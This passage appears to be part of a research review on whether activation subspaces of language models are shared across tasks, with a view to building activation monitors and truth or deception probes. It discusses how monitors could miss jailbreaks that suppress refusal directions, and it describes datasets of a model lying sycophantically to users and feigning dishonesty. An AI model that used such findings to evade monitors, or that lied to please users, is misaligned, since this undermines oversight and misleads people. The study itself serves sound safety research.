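Similar tasks don't necessarily share more directions than dissimilar ones. Two math benchmarks shared 157 directions, compared with an average of 123 for pairs from different categories. But pairs within the commonsense, reasoning and science categories shared 117 to 120, slightly below that average. The shared directions therefore seem to reflect something more general than subject matter.

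*DecodeShare* also reports how well a basis made from a few tasks agrees with the basis made from all eight. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the overlap is already 0.92 with two tasks. The overlap is high partly because the full basis contains 73% of all dimensions, so even a random subspace would have an overlap of 0.73. The two tasks also helped determine the full basis, which raises the overlap further.

### Removing the shared directions

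To test whether the model needs these directions, *DecodeShare* removes them while the model is answering. At each decoding step, it replaces the activation *x* at layer 10 with *x* − *UU*ᵀ*x*, where the columns of *U* are the directions to remove. It then counts how often the model gives the correct option the highest probability.

The table shows accuracy, in percent, after removing 48 directions. "Decode basis" means the shared directions found in generated text, and "prefill basis" means those found at the last token of the prompt. The last column is the expected accuracy of random guessing.

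| Benchmark | Nothing removed | Decode basis removed | Prefill basis removed | Random directions removed | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 53.3 | 23.1 | 54.3 | 53.5 | 20 |
| QASC | 48.9 | 13.7 | 50.3 | 49.5 | 12.5 |
| ARC-Challenge | 51.5 | 26.5 | 50.9 | 51.9 | 25 |
| OpenBookQA | 51.2 | 27.2 | 51.8 | 51.8 | 25 |
| PIQA | 69.1 | 52.7 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 50 |
| LogiQA | 32.1 | 23.2 | 32.7 | 32.1 | 25 |
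| StrategyQA | 49.6 | 52.8 | 49.6 | 49.6 | 50 |

Removing the decode basis lowers accuracy by 19.5 points on average, while removing either of the other two bases makes almost no difference. Without the decode basis, accuracy falls nearly to the level of guessing on every benchmark except StrategyQA, where the model was already guessing.

Random directions are a weak control, since 48 of them hold only about 1% of the variance. Nadaf's persona experiment had the same weakness. *DecodeShare* also ran a much better control, which removed 1,843 non-shared directions that together contain as much squared length as the 126 shared ones. Removing the shared directions reduced accuracy on CommonsenseQA from 51.7% to 21.7%, but accuracy was 54.0% after removing the non-shared ones, so the amount removed can't explain the drop.

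The damage may still come from removing a constant part of the activations. The analysis subtracts each task's mean to find shared directions, but the removal formula deletes the whole component along those directions, including its mean. If later layers depend on a large, steady value along some direction, setting it to zero could disrupt any answer, even if the value carries no information about the question.

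Substituting the component from a different question is a more informative test than restoring the question's own component at every step, which just undoes the removal. On AQuA, a benchmark of mathematical problems, removing the component at layer 10 of Llama-2-7B-Chat turned 169 correct answers into wrong ones. Restoring the original component corrected 127 of them, and substituting one from another question corrected 133. At this layer, the model seems to need only a typical value along the shared directions, not the current question's own value.

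The results differ in later layers. At layer 24 of Qwen2.5-7B, restoring the original component corrected all 122 answers, but a component from another question corrected only 30. Each AQuA question has five options, so 30 is not much better than guessing. The shared coordinates at layer 24 appear to carry information about the specific question, which makes them more promising for a monitor than those at layer 10.

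*A Unified Framework for Decomposing Neural Representations and Analyzing Specialization* (Zhao, 2025) also found differences between layers when comparing a language model trained on more than 60 tasks with models each trained on a single task. The early layers encoded general features, the middle layers quickly became task-specific, and the later layers refined the representations for the task. However, the paper measured similarity with centred kernel alignment, which doesn't change when the activations are rotated, so it can show that two models represent inputs similarly but not that tasks share directions.

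### Tasks left out of the basis

A basis meant for new tasks has to work on a task that wasn't used to choose it. *DecodeShare* tests this by finding the shared directions on all tasks except one and removing them while the model works on the remaining task. When the model wrote out its answers, average accuracy over eight tasks fell from 27.4% to 15.1%, compared with 27.1% for a random control. When it only ranked the options, average accuracy fell from 40.1% to 33.9%.

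This shows that the shared directions matter on tasks left out of the basis, though the loss of 6.2 points in the ranking test is much smaller than the 19.5 points in the table. The two tests used different benchmarks and settings, so the gap may not be due to leaving tasks out. The left-out tasks were also all benchmark questions much like the rest. The share of a new task's variance that the basis captures would be a more useful figure for a monitor, because a basis could contain a few directions that the model needs on every task and still leave most of a new task's normal variation in the residual statistic.

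### Prompts and generated answers

The prefill and decode bases point in quite different directions. The principal angles between the two 48-dimensional subspaces average 80°, not much below the roughly 85° expected for random subspaces. If this result is right, a monitor whose basis comes from prompts could flag ordinary generated text as abnormal, because much of that text's variation would fall outside the shared subspace.

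Sampling error probably accounts for part of the difference. Each prompt has only one last token, so eight tasks supply 1,024 prefill activations, compared with more than 18,000 from decoding. With samples of that size, as shown earlier, the overlap between two estimates of the same direction can be well below 1. Sample size also affects the apparent dimension of the data. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, capturing 95% of the variance took 456 components for prefill and 2,961 for decoding. But when *DecodeShare* used only one decoding step per prompt, decoding took just 644.

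The removal tests in *DecodeShare* also give conflicting results. In a second set of experiments with a different scoring procedure, removing a 126-dimension prefill basis hurt performance about as much as removing a decode basis of the same size on most multiple-choice tasks. On CommonsenseQA, accuracy fell from 55.6% to 20.4% without the prefill basis and to 23.8% without the decode basis. On multiple-choice questions, these experiments contradict the paper's earlier result, although the paper presents them as support for it.

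The difference is clearer when the model has to write out its reasoning. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, removing the decode basis reduced accuracy from 19.6% to 0.3%, while removing the prefill basis left it at 19.1%. The model uses the decode directions throughout its answer. In a similar test, removing them from only the first, middle or last third of the answer reduced accuracy from 25.0% to 14.1%, 6.2% and 12.5% respectively.

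The way the model chooses tokens also affects the basis. In the main experiments, the model always chose the most likely token, but chatbots usually sample tokens according to their probabilities. When Llama-2-7B-Chat did this, the tasks still shared more directions than the null tests predicted, but the average angle between the new basis and the original one was 57° to 71°, though some of this may again be sampling error. Even so, engineers should fit a basis on the kind of activations the monitor will receive. If the monitor will run during generation, those are activations from text generated with the same sampling settings.

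### Answer formats

Benchmarks on different subjects often have a similar format, which could create shared directions. *DecodeShare* includes a sample prompt with instructions to reason step by step and finish with a line containing "Final answer". A model that follows this pattern on every task will produce similar line breaks, option letters and reasoning phrases across subjects.

There is good evidence that format contributes to the overlap. One analysis measures how closely each direction aligns with the directions the model uses to predict particular tokens. At layer 28 of Llama-2-7B, shared directions align more than the others with line breaks (0.374 against 0.204), the standard wording of answers (0.283 against 0.213) and digits (0.314 against 0.261). For sentiment words, the figures are almost equal (0.171 and 0.176).

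Removing the shared directions also disrupts the format of written answers. The share of answers that ended properly fell from 90.8% to 45.3%, and the share from which an answer could be extracted fell from 70.5% to 51.5%. This disruption doesn't fully explain the loss of accuracy, because when the researchers controlled the format of the final answer, accuracy was still only 16.4%, compared with 26.8% with random directions removed.

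The shared directions also do more than select an answer letter. Removing the same basis lowered accuracy by 11.7 points when the options were letters, 10.9 when they were labels such as "Option A", and 7.8 when the model had to score the full text of each option. The researchers also split a 32-dimensional shared subspace into three directions close to the model's output and 29 others. Removing the three did not hurt accuracy, while removing the 29 lowered it by 16.8 points.

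The shared directions therefore seem to reflect both answer format and some of the processing behind the answer. A monitor has to handle emails, code, tool calls and long conversations, whose formats are much less alike. It would be useful to repeat the analysis with the same questions in several formats and with different questions in the same format.

*DecodeShare* also tests models that are now old. The four main models date from 2023 and 2024, and the largest model, Llama-2-70B, is from 2023. Llama-2-70B had far fewer shared directions than the smaller models, with 21, 2 and 13 out of 8,192 at three layers. The experiments show which directions a model needs to answer questions, but they don't include harmful requests or a monitor, so they don't show which directions would help detect harm.

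### Concentrated variance and massive activations

Some studies find that a few directions account for much more of the variance. In *Functional Subspace, Where Language Models Can Use Vector Algebra to Solve Problems*, Lee and Vijayan (2026) gave six models simple tasks such as finding antonyms and naming capital cities. Each task had 200 prompts, each containing five worked examples and a new question. Thirty principal components accounted for 40% to 90% of the variance in the activations, which had roughly 5,000 dimensions.

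Lee and Vijayan's design probably explains much of the contrast with *DecodeShare*. They used every token in the prompts, which repeat the same markers for questions and answers. The activations formed separate clusters for question words, answer words and markers, so much of the variance may just reflect differences between these kinds of token. They also computed the components separately for each task, so their results show that variance can be concentrated in a few directions within one task, but not that these directions are the same across tasks.

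Massive activations could concentrate variance in a few directions and make tasks appear to share them. In many language models, a few entries of the residual stream have enormous values at certain tokens, especially the first one, almost regardless of the text's content. If the analysis includes those tokens, these entries may dominate the principal components. Every task would then have the same leading directions, but those directions would contain hardly any information about the task or possible harm.

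This can't be the main reason for the shared directions in *DecodeShare*. The study uses only generated tokens and the last token of each prompt, which excludes the first token. Subtracting each task's mean also removes any constant value. If a few huge entries still dominated, a handful of components would account for most of the variance, but only one direction in Llama-2-7B-Chat has at least 1% of the variance on every task, and 109 pass the usual threshold. Lee and Vijayan include the first token, but they scale every activation to length one, which limits how much a single token can contribute.

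Massive activations remain a plausible explanation for some of the removal results, because the removal formula also deletes constant values. At layer 48 of Llama-2-70B, removing the shared subspace reduced average accuracy on four benchmarks by 20.3 points. The shared set at that layer contained only two directions. If those were the two that the researchers removed, it would be surprising if they carried the information for all those answers, but less surprising if they held large values that later layers depend on. *DecodeShare* does not run two simple tests that could help check this. One would replace each component with its average instead of zero. The other would delete the few largest entries before looking for shared directions and count how many shared directions remain.

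Other general properties of text could create shared directions without any extreme values. Line breaks, digits and punctuation occur in most tasks, and every token has a position. A T-squared or residual statistic can use shared directions whatever their origin, as long as they describe normal activations on every task. But directions that encode line breaks and positions may do little to help a probe detect harm.

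### Languages as groups

Languages allow a cleaner comparison, since the same model can process similar text in many of them. In *The Geometry of Multilingual Language Model Representations*, Chang, Tu and Bergen (2022) studied 88 languages in XLM-R, an older model that fills in missing words. For each language, they computed the mean of 262,000 activations and the principal components that account for 90% of the variance. The median number of components was 335 out of 768.

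They then projected one language's activations onto another language's subspace and measured how well the model still predicted words. Predictions became much worse when the subspace kept the other language's mean. When they moved the subspace to the first language's mean, predictions in the middle layers were only moderately worse than with that language's own subspace. The languages therefore differed mostly in their means, rather than in the directions along which their activations varied.

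Comparing the covariance matrices directly gave a similar result. In layers 6 to 11, the average difference between two languages was equivalent to rotating the axes by less than 5°, or to multiplying or dividing the spread along every axis by less than 1.6. The 88 languages therefore agree closely, but a difference of that size could still change a monitor's false-alarm rate, so each language might need its own threshold.

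Chang and colleagues also found that some of the axes shared across languages encode parts of speech, and others encode a token's position in the text. Position may play a smaller role in newer models. XLM-R adds a position vector to each token, whereas Llama models encode position by rotating vectors inside the attention mechanism.

Newer work shows that the means themselves can be hard to estimate. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026) gave four recent models math problems in 11 languages. They built a ten-dimensional subspace from the differences between the language means and tested it on a second set of problems. At its worst layers, which were in the middle of the models, the subspace captured only 24% to 45% of the change in activations when a problem was translated.

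Ordinary principal components, computed without language labels, captured 26.5% in one model and 34.6% in another, slightly more than the language subspace did. A subspace may therefore appear to represent language partly because it contains directions in which activations vary a lot anyway.

After removing the subspace, Punglia and colleagues could still train a linear classifier to identify the language with more than 99.7% accuracy. Eleven means can differ in at most ten dimensions, so the removal should erase nearly all the differences between the means on the original problems. The classifier's success on the second set implies that the means there also differed in other directions. An engineer who adds a new source of data to a monitor should therefore estimate a new mean for that source, even if the task and language are the same.

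### Bases for compressing keys and values

Engineers already use shared bases to save memory. Attention compares the current token with stored vectors called keys, then reads information from other stored vectors called values. The cache of keys and values grows with the length of the text, so several methods compress it by projecting the vectors onto fewer directions. They find these directions on a sample of calibration text and use them on all other text.

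In *Loki*, Singhania, Singh and colleagues (2024) computed principal components for the keys of 11 models on web text, books and Wikipedia articles. On average, about 80 of the usual 128 dimensions accounted for 90% of the variance, and the number needed in each layer was similar for all three datasets. This doesn't show that the important directions were the same across datasets. Any two 80-dimensional subspaces of a 128-dimensional space must share at least 32 dimensions, and random ones have an average overlap of 0.63.

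Tests of whether a basis works on other data tell us more, and the reported results are encouraging:

- According to *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026), a review of such methods, the choice of calibration text appears to have limited influence on Loki.
- *KV Cache Transform Coding for Compact Storage in LLM Inference* (2025) fits one set of principal components per model, using equal amounts of web text and mathematical reasoning, and reports that this is sufficient for a wide range of tasks.
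- *TraceKV* (2026) compresses a model that reasons about images. It still beats the method it was compared with when the calibration data come from a different dataset.
- Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *BasisKV*, fit a compressed form of the values on web text alone. With 75% of the original size, Qwen3-8B averaged 69.6% on seven benchmarks, compared with 70.4% without compression.

These results suggest that a basis from varied text can describe many tasks reasonably well, but monitoring is a harder test. The results are for keys and values, which are small vectors inside separate attention heads, rather than for the residual stream. The methods also keep a large share of the dimensions, whereas a shared monitor would ideally keep perhaps 50 out of thousands. Most importantly, compression succeeds if the model's answers stay about the same on average, so it can discard low-variance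 directions that rarely affect an answer. An attack may be visible in those directions.

### Specific behaviours and the shared subspace

*DecodeShare* provides a little evidence on how directions for particular behaviours relate to the shared ones. It examines steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. It compares one that makes Llama-2-7B-Chat talk like a pirate with the leading principal components of activations from ordinary generated text.

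The first 16 components contained 22% of the vector's squared length. The first 128 contained 30%, about ten times what we would expect from 128 random directions, so the behaviour isn't separate from the model's ordinary activity. But the other 70% lies outside those 128 directions, even though the activations vary most along them. Steering vectors for three classification tasks, including judging whether a film review is positive, had only about 15% of their squared length in a basis of shared directions.

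## Do different tasks keep their answers in the same directions?

Tasks tend to share directions when they need the same intermediate quantity, such as a sum. The directions that identify the correct answer seem to differ between benchmarks, though *DecodeShare* found directions along which activations vary on every task.

### Readout subspaces on three benchmarks

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Same Benchmark, Same Subspace*, used a method they call readout subspace analysis to compare the directions that carry correct answers. Without changing the model, they take its activations on a benchmark and find the low-dimensional subspace in which a linear rule separates correct answers from wrong ones. They studied 50 models from six architecture families on MMLU (academic and professional subjects), MedQA (medical exams) and AGIEval (exams such as college admission tests).

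*Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) shows how to get a subspace from a multiple-choice probe. The probe has one weight vector per option and picks the option with the highest score. Adding the same vector to every weight vector changes all the scores by the same amount, so it can't change the choice. The method therefore subtracts the average weight vector from each weight vector and takes the span of the results. With four options, this span has at most three dimensions. Two random three-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space have an expected overlap of 0.0007.

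Comparing models is harder, because two models can hold the same information along different axes. Kim and Lee use a measure called the Gram cosine, which doesn't depend on the choice of axes. A Gram matrix is a table of inner products between vectors, and rotating all the vectors together leaves it unchanged. The cosine between two such tables *G*₁ and *G*₂ is

tr(*G*₁*G*₂)/(‖*G*₁‖ ‖*G*₂‖)

where ‖*G*‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. It equals 1 if the tables are proportional.

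On the same benchmark, the Gram cosine between different models' readout subspaces reached 0.87 but was typically lower, compared with about 0.001 for random subspaces. Across benchmarks, the subspaces were nearly orthogonal, although those for benchmarks with similar cognitive demands partly overlapped. Kim and Lee conclude that the benchmark, not the model, determines which directions hold the answers.

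### Noise, format and the angle between probes

Sampling error can make probes look orthogonal even if their true directions are identical, as it can with principal components. Suppose correct and wrong answers differ by 3 standard deviations along one of 4,096 equally noisy directions. If we fit two probes to separate samples of 1,000 answers, half of them correct, by taking the difference between the means of correct and wrong answers, their overlap will be about 0.13. With 10,000 answers each, it rises to about 0.72.

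But noise alone probably can't explain why the directions are nearly orthogonal. If the true difference were only 1 standard deviation, the overlap with 1,000 answers would fall to 0.003, but each probe would have an AUROC of just 0.57 on new questions. Kim and Lee report that their probes were consistently at least as accurate as the models' own answers, so the probes can't be this noisy.

A more serious problem is that accurate probes can have very different weights and still produce nearly the same scores. Suppose activations have a variance of 100 along one direction and 0.01 along each of two others. Two probes both have a weight of 1 on the first direction, but one has a weight of 10 on the second and the other has a weight of 10 on the third. The overlap between the probes is 0.0001, yet their scores have a correlation of 0.99, because the activations hardly vary along the directions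 with large weights. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* therefore measures both the angles between subspaces and the similarity of the projected examples.

Answer format is less likely to explain the low overlap. All three benchmarks rely heavily on multiple-choice questions, so a probe that detected only the option letter would make them look alike. Differences in prompt wording or the number of options could still lower the overlap. The best checks would be varying the format of the same questions and running a split-half test on each benchmark.

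The agreement between models also needs a control. All the models answer the same questions, so chance features of those questions could make the probes' directions similar. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) describes a related difficulty in video-language models. It used shared inputs to rotate one model's activations onto another's, and a probe then kept a median of 90% of the performance of the second model's own probe. The probe didn't transfer without the rotation. The paper notes that a rotation in high dimensions can align almost anything, and claims only that the readout isn't specific to one model.

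Subspaces within one model can be compared without rotating them first. *Subspace Chronicles* (2023) used principal angles to compare the probe subspaces of different linguistic tasks, a method that works even if the tasks share no inputs.

### Directions a probe reads and directions a model uses

A probe shows where information can be read, which may not be where the model uses it. In *When and How Long?*, Fadnavis, Kanakaraj and Wyss (2026) asked Gemma 2 2B how many days lie between two dates. A probe recovered the day of the year almost perfectly, but removing the probe's directions lowered the model's accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points, no more than removing random ones. Removing a different subspace, found by searching for directions on which the answer depends, lowered accuracy from 42% to 0%. The average angle between the two subspaces was 88°, which is what we would expect from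 random subspaces.

Part of the explanation is that a least-squares probe has weights proportional to

Σ⁻¹*c*

where Σ is the covariance of the activations and *c* is the average product of activation and label. The weights therefore depend on how activations vary as well as on the label. Suppose the label shifts activations equally along two axes on both tasks, but the variances are 10 and 1 on one task and 1 and 10 on the other. The probes' weights are then proportional to (0.1, 1) and (1, 0.1), and their overlap is only 0.04. Two benchmarks could keep their answers in the same direction and still produce nearly orthogonal probes.

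Fadnavis and colleagues argue that their result undermines probes as safety monitors, because a probe could remain confident after the model has stopped using the information it reads. This is a real risk when the inputs change. But a monitor can use information about harm that the model doesn't use. They also found that a probe could decode dates from Pythia 1.4B before the model was trained. A probe can evidently pick up properties of the input text, which might also explain some of the agreement Kim and Lee found between models. Repeating their analysis on untrained models would help check this.

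### A two-dimensional subspace for logic

Kean and Boix-Adsera (2026), in *Logical subspace in LLMs*, looked for the directions that a model needs by removing everything else. A minimal viable subspace is the smallest one they can find at a given layer that preserves performance on a task. At every token, they replace the activation *h* with

*μ* + *UU*ᵀ(*h* − *μ*)

where the columns of *U* are the directions to keep and *μ* is the average activation on unrelated text. Everything outside the subspace takes its average value instead of zero, which avoids one of the problems with the removal tests in *DecodeShare*.

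They choose *U* to minimise

average over prompts of KL(*p* ‖ *p*ᵤ)

where *p* is the model's normal probability distribution for the next token and *p*ᵤ is the distribution after the projection. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. The search needs no labelled answers because it only tries to reproduce the model's own output. They repeat it with different numbers of directions and record how much accuracy each subspace preserves on new questions. A smaller subspace could exist that the search missed.

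The task was to answer 1 if a short conditional argument was valid and 2 if it was invalid. Two of the 4,096 dimensions at layer 22 were enough in Qwen3-8B, and one of the 3,840 at layer 21 was enough in Gemma-4-12B. The table gives accuracy averaged over the two models. The three logic tests used new content, new phrasings and invented words.

| Activations at the chosen layer | Accuracy on the three logic tests | Factual questions, word recall, a colour-naming test and multiplication |
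|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 97–99% | normal |
| Logic subspace removed | 50–51% | largely unaffected |
| Only the logic subspace kept | 96–99% | at or below chance |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy on the logic tests. The subspace was found using ordinary words, so the result with invented words suggests that the subspace represents the form of the argument rather than its subject.

PrOntoQA, a test of multi-step deduction, was an exception. Removing the logic subspace hurt performance, and so did keeping only that subspace, perhaps because longer deductions need these directions together with others. But Qwen3-8B was right only 74% of the time without any intervention, so there was little room to measure the effect.

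Kean and Boix-Adsera fitted subspaces only for logic. Their experiment shows that several other tasks don't require the logic directions at these layers, but it doesn't show where the information for those tasks is stored or how much their subspaces overlap with one another.

### Why the final layers look shared

In the final layers, keeping only the logic subspace also preserves many of the other tasks, probably because most of them require an answer of 1 or 2 too. Near its output, the model has to turn its answer into one of these digits, whatever the question was about.

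Kean and Boix-Adsera tested this by asking the same two-option MMLU questions with the options labeled either A and B or 1 and 2. Before any intervention, accuracy with the two sets of labels differed by at most 0.6 points. When they removed the logic subspace from the last layer they examined in Qwen3-8B, accuracy with 1 and 2 fell to 0%, but accuracy with A and B was unaffected. Random guessing between 1 and 2 would score about 50%, so the model had apparently stopped giving either label. In Gemma-4-12B, accuracy fell with both sets of labels, and the difference between them was smaller.

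This explanation doesn't apply at layers 21 and 22, where removing the logic subspace didn't impair other tasks that used the same digits. The subspace at those layers must therefore contain more than the choice of label. A monitor that uses a basis fitted to the last layers may appear to work on many tasks only because their answers have the same format.

### Arithmetic and countdowns

Some tasks share directions in the middle layers. *Arithmetic in the Wild* studied how Llama-3.1-8B adds numbers and answers questions about months, weekdays and hours, such as which month comes five months after March. The researchers used distributed alignment search, which looks for a subspace that holds a chosen quantity. It adjusts the subspace until copying its contents from one prompt into another changes the answer as predicted. They ran the search separately for each task and kept 8 dimensions each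 for months and weekdays, and 16 each for hours and addition.

On all four tasks, the model combined its two inputs at layer 18, and the overlap between the tasks' subspaces peaked at similar layers. The copying experiments give stronger evidence than this overlap that the tasks share a subspace. When the researchers copied the contents for 6 + 8 from an addition prompt into a question about months, the model tended to answer February, the fourteenth month counting past December. Across months, weekdays and hours, such copying produced the predicted answer at least 40% of the time, compared with 4% to 14% for guessing.

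Copying from the months task into the addition task produced the expected sum in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were too large by exactly 100. The model never answered with a month. However, each experiment copied the combined subspace of both tasks, so the results don't show whether either task's subspace would be enough on its own.

The tasks also share neurons. Twenty-eight neurons in layer 18 write strongly into the addition subspace, and they include nearly all the neurons important for the other three tasks. Disabling these 28 reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while disabling all the other neurons of this kind in the layer reduced it only to 86%. But the sharing ends by layers 22 to 25, where the model represents its answer on a circle of months, weekdays or hours, depending on the task.

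Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, found another shared quantity in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the distance to the end of a text. They asked the model for sentences with a set number of words. Three attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, read the target length at layer 18, and their combined response grew stronger as the end approached. The same heads were active in other tasks, including formatting tables and predicting where a quoted tweet would end.

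Given two random strings of the same length, the model can also infer that a third will have that length. The researchers ran the model on strings of 30, 40 or 50 characters, but replaced the activations at the closing marks with those from strings of 10 to 24 characters. The model usually predicted that the third string would end near the shorter length, almost as accurately as when the prompt contained short strings.

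Dunefsky and colleagues then compared how three tasks represent length: sentences, random strings and DNA sequences. For each length in one task, they found the length in another whose vector was most similar. The matching lengths lay close to a straight line, with *r*² between 0.93 and 0.97. The slope can differ from 1 because the tasks measure length in different units. A monitor that read length from these directions would therefore need a separate conversion for each task, even though the tasks share an encoding. The vectors come from a single attention head rather than the residual stream, so the result doesn't show that a residual-stream basis would capture them.

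### Subspaces for refusing different requests

*A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, 2026) compares safety behaviours, which is more relevant to monitoring. It studies five kinds of request that models may refuse, including requests for violence, pirated material and scams. For each request, the researchers took the difference between the activation after an instruction to comply and the activation after an instruction to follow safety policies strictly. They then used the first two principal components of these differences in each category as that category's subspace.

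Before measuring overlap, they removed two directions closely related to the decision to refuse, because these directions made all the categories look alike. They also removed each category's original subspace, including those two directions, from the model's activations. The last two columns show how much this changed the difference in log-probability between the words "REFUSE" and "COMPLY".

| Model | Overlap between categories | Random overlap | Effect on the same category | Average effect on the others |
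|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.667 | 0.0005 | 4.06 | 3.71 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.266 | 0.0006 | 5.03 | 4.73 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.332 | 0.0005 | 3.11 | 2.99 |

Removing one category's subspace therefore affected the other categories almost as much as its own, while removing random subspaces had effects of 0.025 or less. But overlap alone didn't reliably predict the size of the effect on another category, which also depended on how closely the removed subspace aligned with the decision directions.

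Random subspaces are a weak baseline here, as they were in Nadaf's persona experiment. All five categories used the same pair of instructions and the same answer words, which could raise the overlap. Subtracting the average difference removes the constant effect of the instructions, but not its variation from request to request. A useful comparison would be the overlap between categories of harmless requests under the same instructions.

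The directions that Sharma and colleagues removed before measuring overlap may be the most useful for a monitor, because every category shares them. However, they track whether the model is about to refuse. A successful jailbreak stops the model from refusing without making the request safer, so a monitor that relied on these directions could miss the jailbreak.

### Identical covariances, orthogonal readouts

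As in the earlier example of medical and coding requests, activations on two tasks can vary in the same way while their labels lie in different directions. The readouts can be orthogonal even if the covariance matrices are identical. Suppose activations on tasks A and B have variances of 9, 4, 1 and 1 along the same four axes, and half the requests on each task are harmful. On task A, harmful requests average 0.9 and harmless ones −0.9 along axis 3. Each group has a variance of 0.19 around its own average, so the total variance along the axis is 0.9² + 0.19 = 1. On task B, the same split occurs along axis 4 instead. The covariance matrices are identical, so the common principal components condition holds exactly, but the overlap between the readouts is zero.

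The table shows the AUROC of four probes if the activations are otherwise independent and normally distributed.

| Probe | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| Axis 3 only | 0.998 | 0.5 |
| Axis 4 only | 0.5 | 0.998 |
| Equal weights on axes 3 and 4 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Any probe on axes 1 and 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Axes 1 and 2 contain 87% of the variance on both tasks but no information about harm. A basis with all four axes works for both tasks as long as each task has its own weights. Using the same weights for both is worse because each task's score then includes the other task's readout axis, which only adds noise. If ten tasks followed the same pattern, each with its own readout axis, equal weights on all ten readout axes would give an AUROC of only 0.66.

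Qwen3-8B is a more extreme real example because of its massive activations. From layer 6 onward, a single entry of the residual stream accounts for 99.98% of the variance. Yet the logic subspaces in late layers overlap no more than chance with this entry and another unusually large one. If an engineer included the first token and kept just enough principal components to explain 99.9% of the variance, the basis at layer 22 would have one dimension and contain almost nothing of the logic subspace. Kean and Boix-Adsera suggest testing whether a selection of principal components could replace their fitted subspace, but they haven't run that test.

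Evidence that activations vary along the same directions is therefore compatible with Kim and Lee's finding that benchmarks have separate readouts. The cases of reuse are also compatible with it, because tasks that need the same quantity, such as a sum or the remaining length, can share the directions for that quantity and then use it to produce different answers.

A basis that includes every known task's readout can be small. If 50 tasks each had a three-dimensional readout at right angles to all the others, the basis would need 150 dimensions, less than 4% of a 4,096-dimensional activation. But an engineer would have to choose these directions using labels or the model's behaviour. Each task might still need its own weights within the basis, and so its own labelled examples.

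New tasks are the harder problem. If a new task's readout pointed in a random direction, a 150-dimensional basis would contain on average only 3.7% of its squared length, no matter how many earlier tasks the basis worked for. The basis would do better if the model represents harm the same way across tasks, as it does a sum. Tests of truth and deception probes on unfamiliar tasks provide direct evidence about this.

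## Does a detector trained on some tasks work on others?

A detector often works on new tasks that resemble its training tasks, but it can fail completely on others. A probe that recognises false statements about science usually recognises false statements about fiction too, but it may miss lies that a model tells to please its user. Training one probe on all these cases can fix this. Most of the evidence concerns truth and deception, because researchers can easily produce labelled examples in several domains.

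### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B with true and false statements of five kinds:

- definitional, such as "A triangle has three sides"
- empirical, such as the temperature at which water boils
- logical, such as "99 < 100"
- fictional, such as "Peter Pan can fly"
- ethical, where the model judges whether an action is wrong

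Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote the first four sets, with about 1,200 statements each. Some of the false statements add "not", while others change a number or swap a name, so a probe can't succeed just by detecting negation. The ethical set contains 4,000 short examples from an existing dataset.

They also built two datasets of less ordinary lies. For sycophantic lying, they asked Llama multiple-choice science questions, then asked again after adding a biography of an expert user who preferred a particular answer. They counted a response as a lie if Llama switched from its original answer to the user's, which it did 8.5% of the time. They paired each lie with an honest case with the same question and biography, except that the user preferred the model's original answer. The model agrees with the user in both cases, so a detector can't identify the lie from agreement alone.

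The other dataset contains "expectation-inverted" lies. The prompt tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so a true statement violates the user's expectation and counts as the lie. Whether this is really lying is debatable, but the dataset separates what is true from what the user asked for.

The probes used logistic regression on activations from layer 33, averaged over the tokens of the answer. Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on new examples from its own dataset. Probes trained on any of the five kinds of truth also worked well on the other four. For example, a probe trained on definitional statements scored 0.99 on empirical ones. Transfer was more selective on three older tests of deception, which involve insider trading, role-play and deliberate underperformance. The probes scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lies.

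In the opposite direction, a probe trained on expectation-inverted lies had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth. An AUROC below 0.5 means the ranking is partly reversed, which makes sense for a probe that learned to classify true statements as lies. But a probe that detected only literal truth should score close to 0 on the inverted dataset, rather than the observed 0.55. The instruction to be dishonest therefore seems to change how the model represents the statements, as well as which ones count as lies.

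Ying and colleagues then trained a single probe on all the datasets together. It performed about as well on each dataset as the best of the individual probes. So there is a direction that works on all of them, although training on one dataset doesn't find it. Their truthfulness spectrum hypothesis proposes that models have truth directions ranging from ones that work in every domain to ones that work in only one, and that an ordinary probe picks up a mixture of these.

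### Mahalanobis cosine similarity

The angle between two probes is a poor guide to whether they transfer. For most pairs of datasets, the cosine between the probes was near zero, even when one probe worked almost perfectly on the other's data. Ying and colleagues therefore used the Mahalanobis cosine similarity:

cos_Σ(*w*_A, *w*_B) = *w*_Aᵀ Σ *w*_B / (√(*w*_Aᵀ Σ *w*_A) √(*w*_Bᵀ Σ *w*_B))

Here *w*_A and *w*_B are the weights of the two probes, and Σ is the covariance of the activations on the test dataset. The numerator is the covariance between the two probes' scores, and the denominator is the product of the scores' standard deviations. The Mahalanobis cosine is therefore the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. The two accurate probes in the earlier example, which had an overlap of 0.0001, had a Mahalanobis cosine of 0.99.

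Across pairs of datasets, a linear fit using this measure explained 98% of the variation in AUROC, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The ordinary cosine does worse because activations vary mostly in a few directions. The effective dimension of the data is below 100 out of 8,192 according to the paper, but below 200 according to its appendix. Two probes can have very different weights in the thousands of remaining directions, which makes the angle between them large but hardly affects their scores.

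These activations have an effective dimension below 100, while one model in *DecodeShare* needed 1,490 directions for 80% of its variance. The lower figure looks much more favourable to a small basis, but the activations are averages over short statements, and averaging probably removes much of the variation between tokens. The leading components may also lack the truth signal. When Ying and colleagues plotted the two components with the most variance, true and false statements were mixed together.

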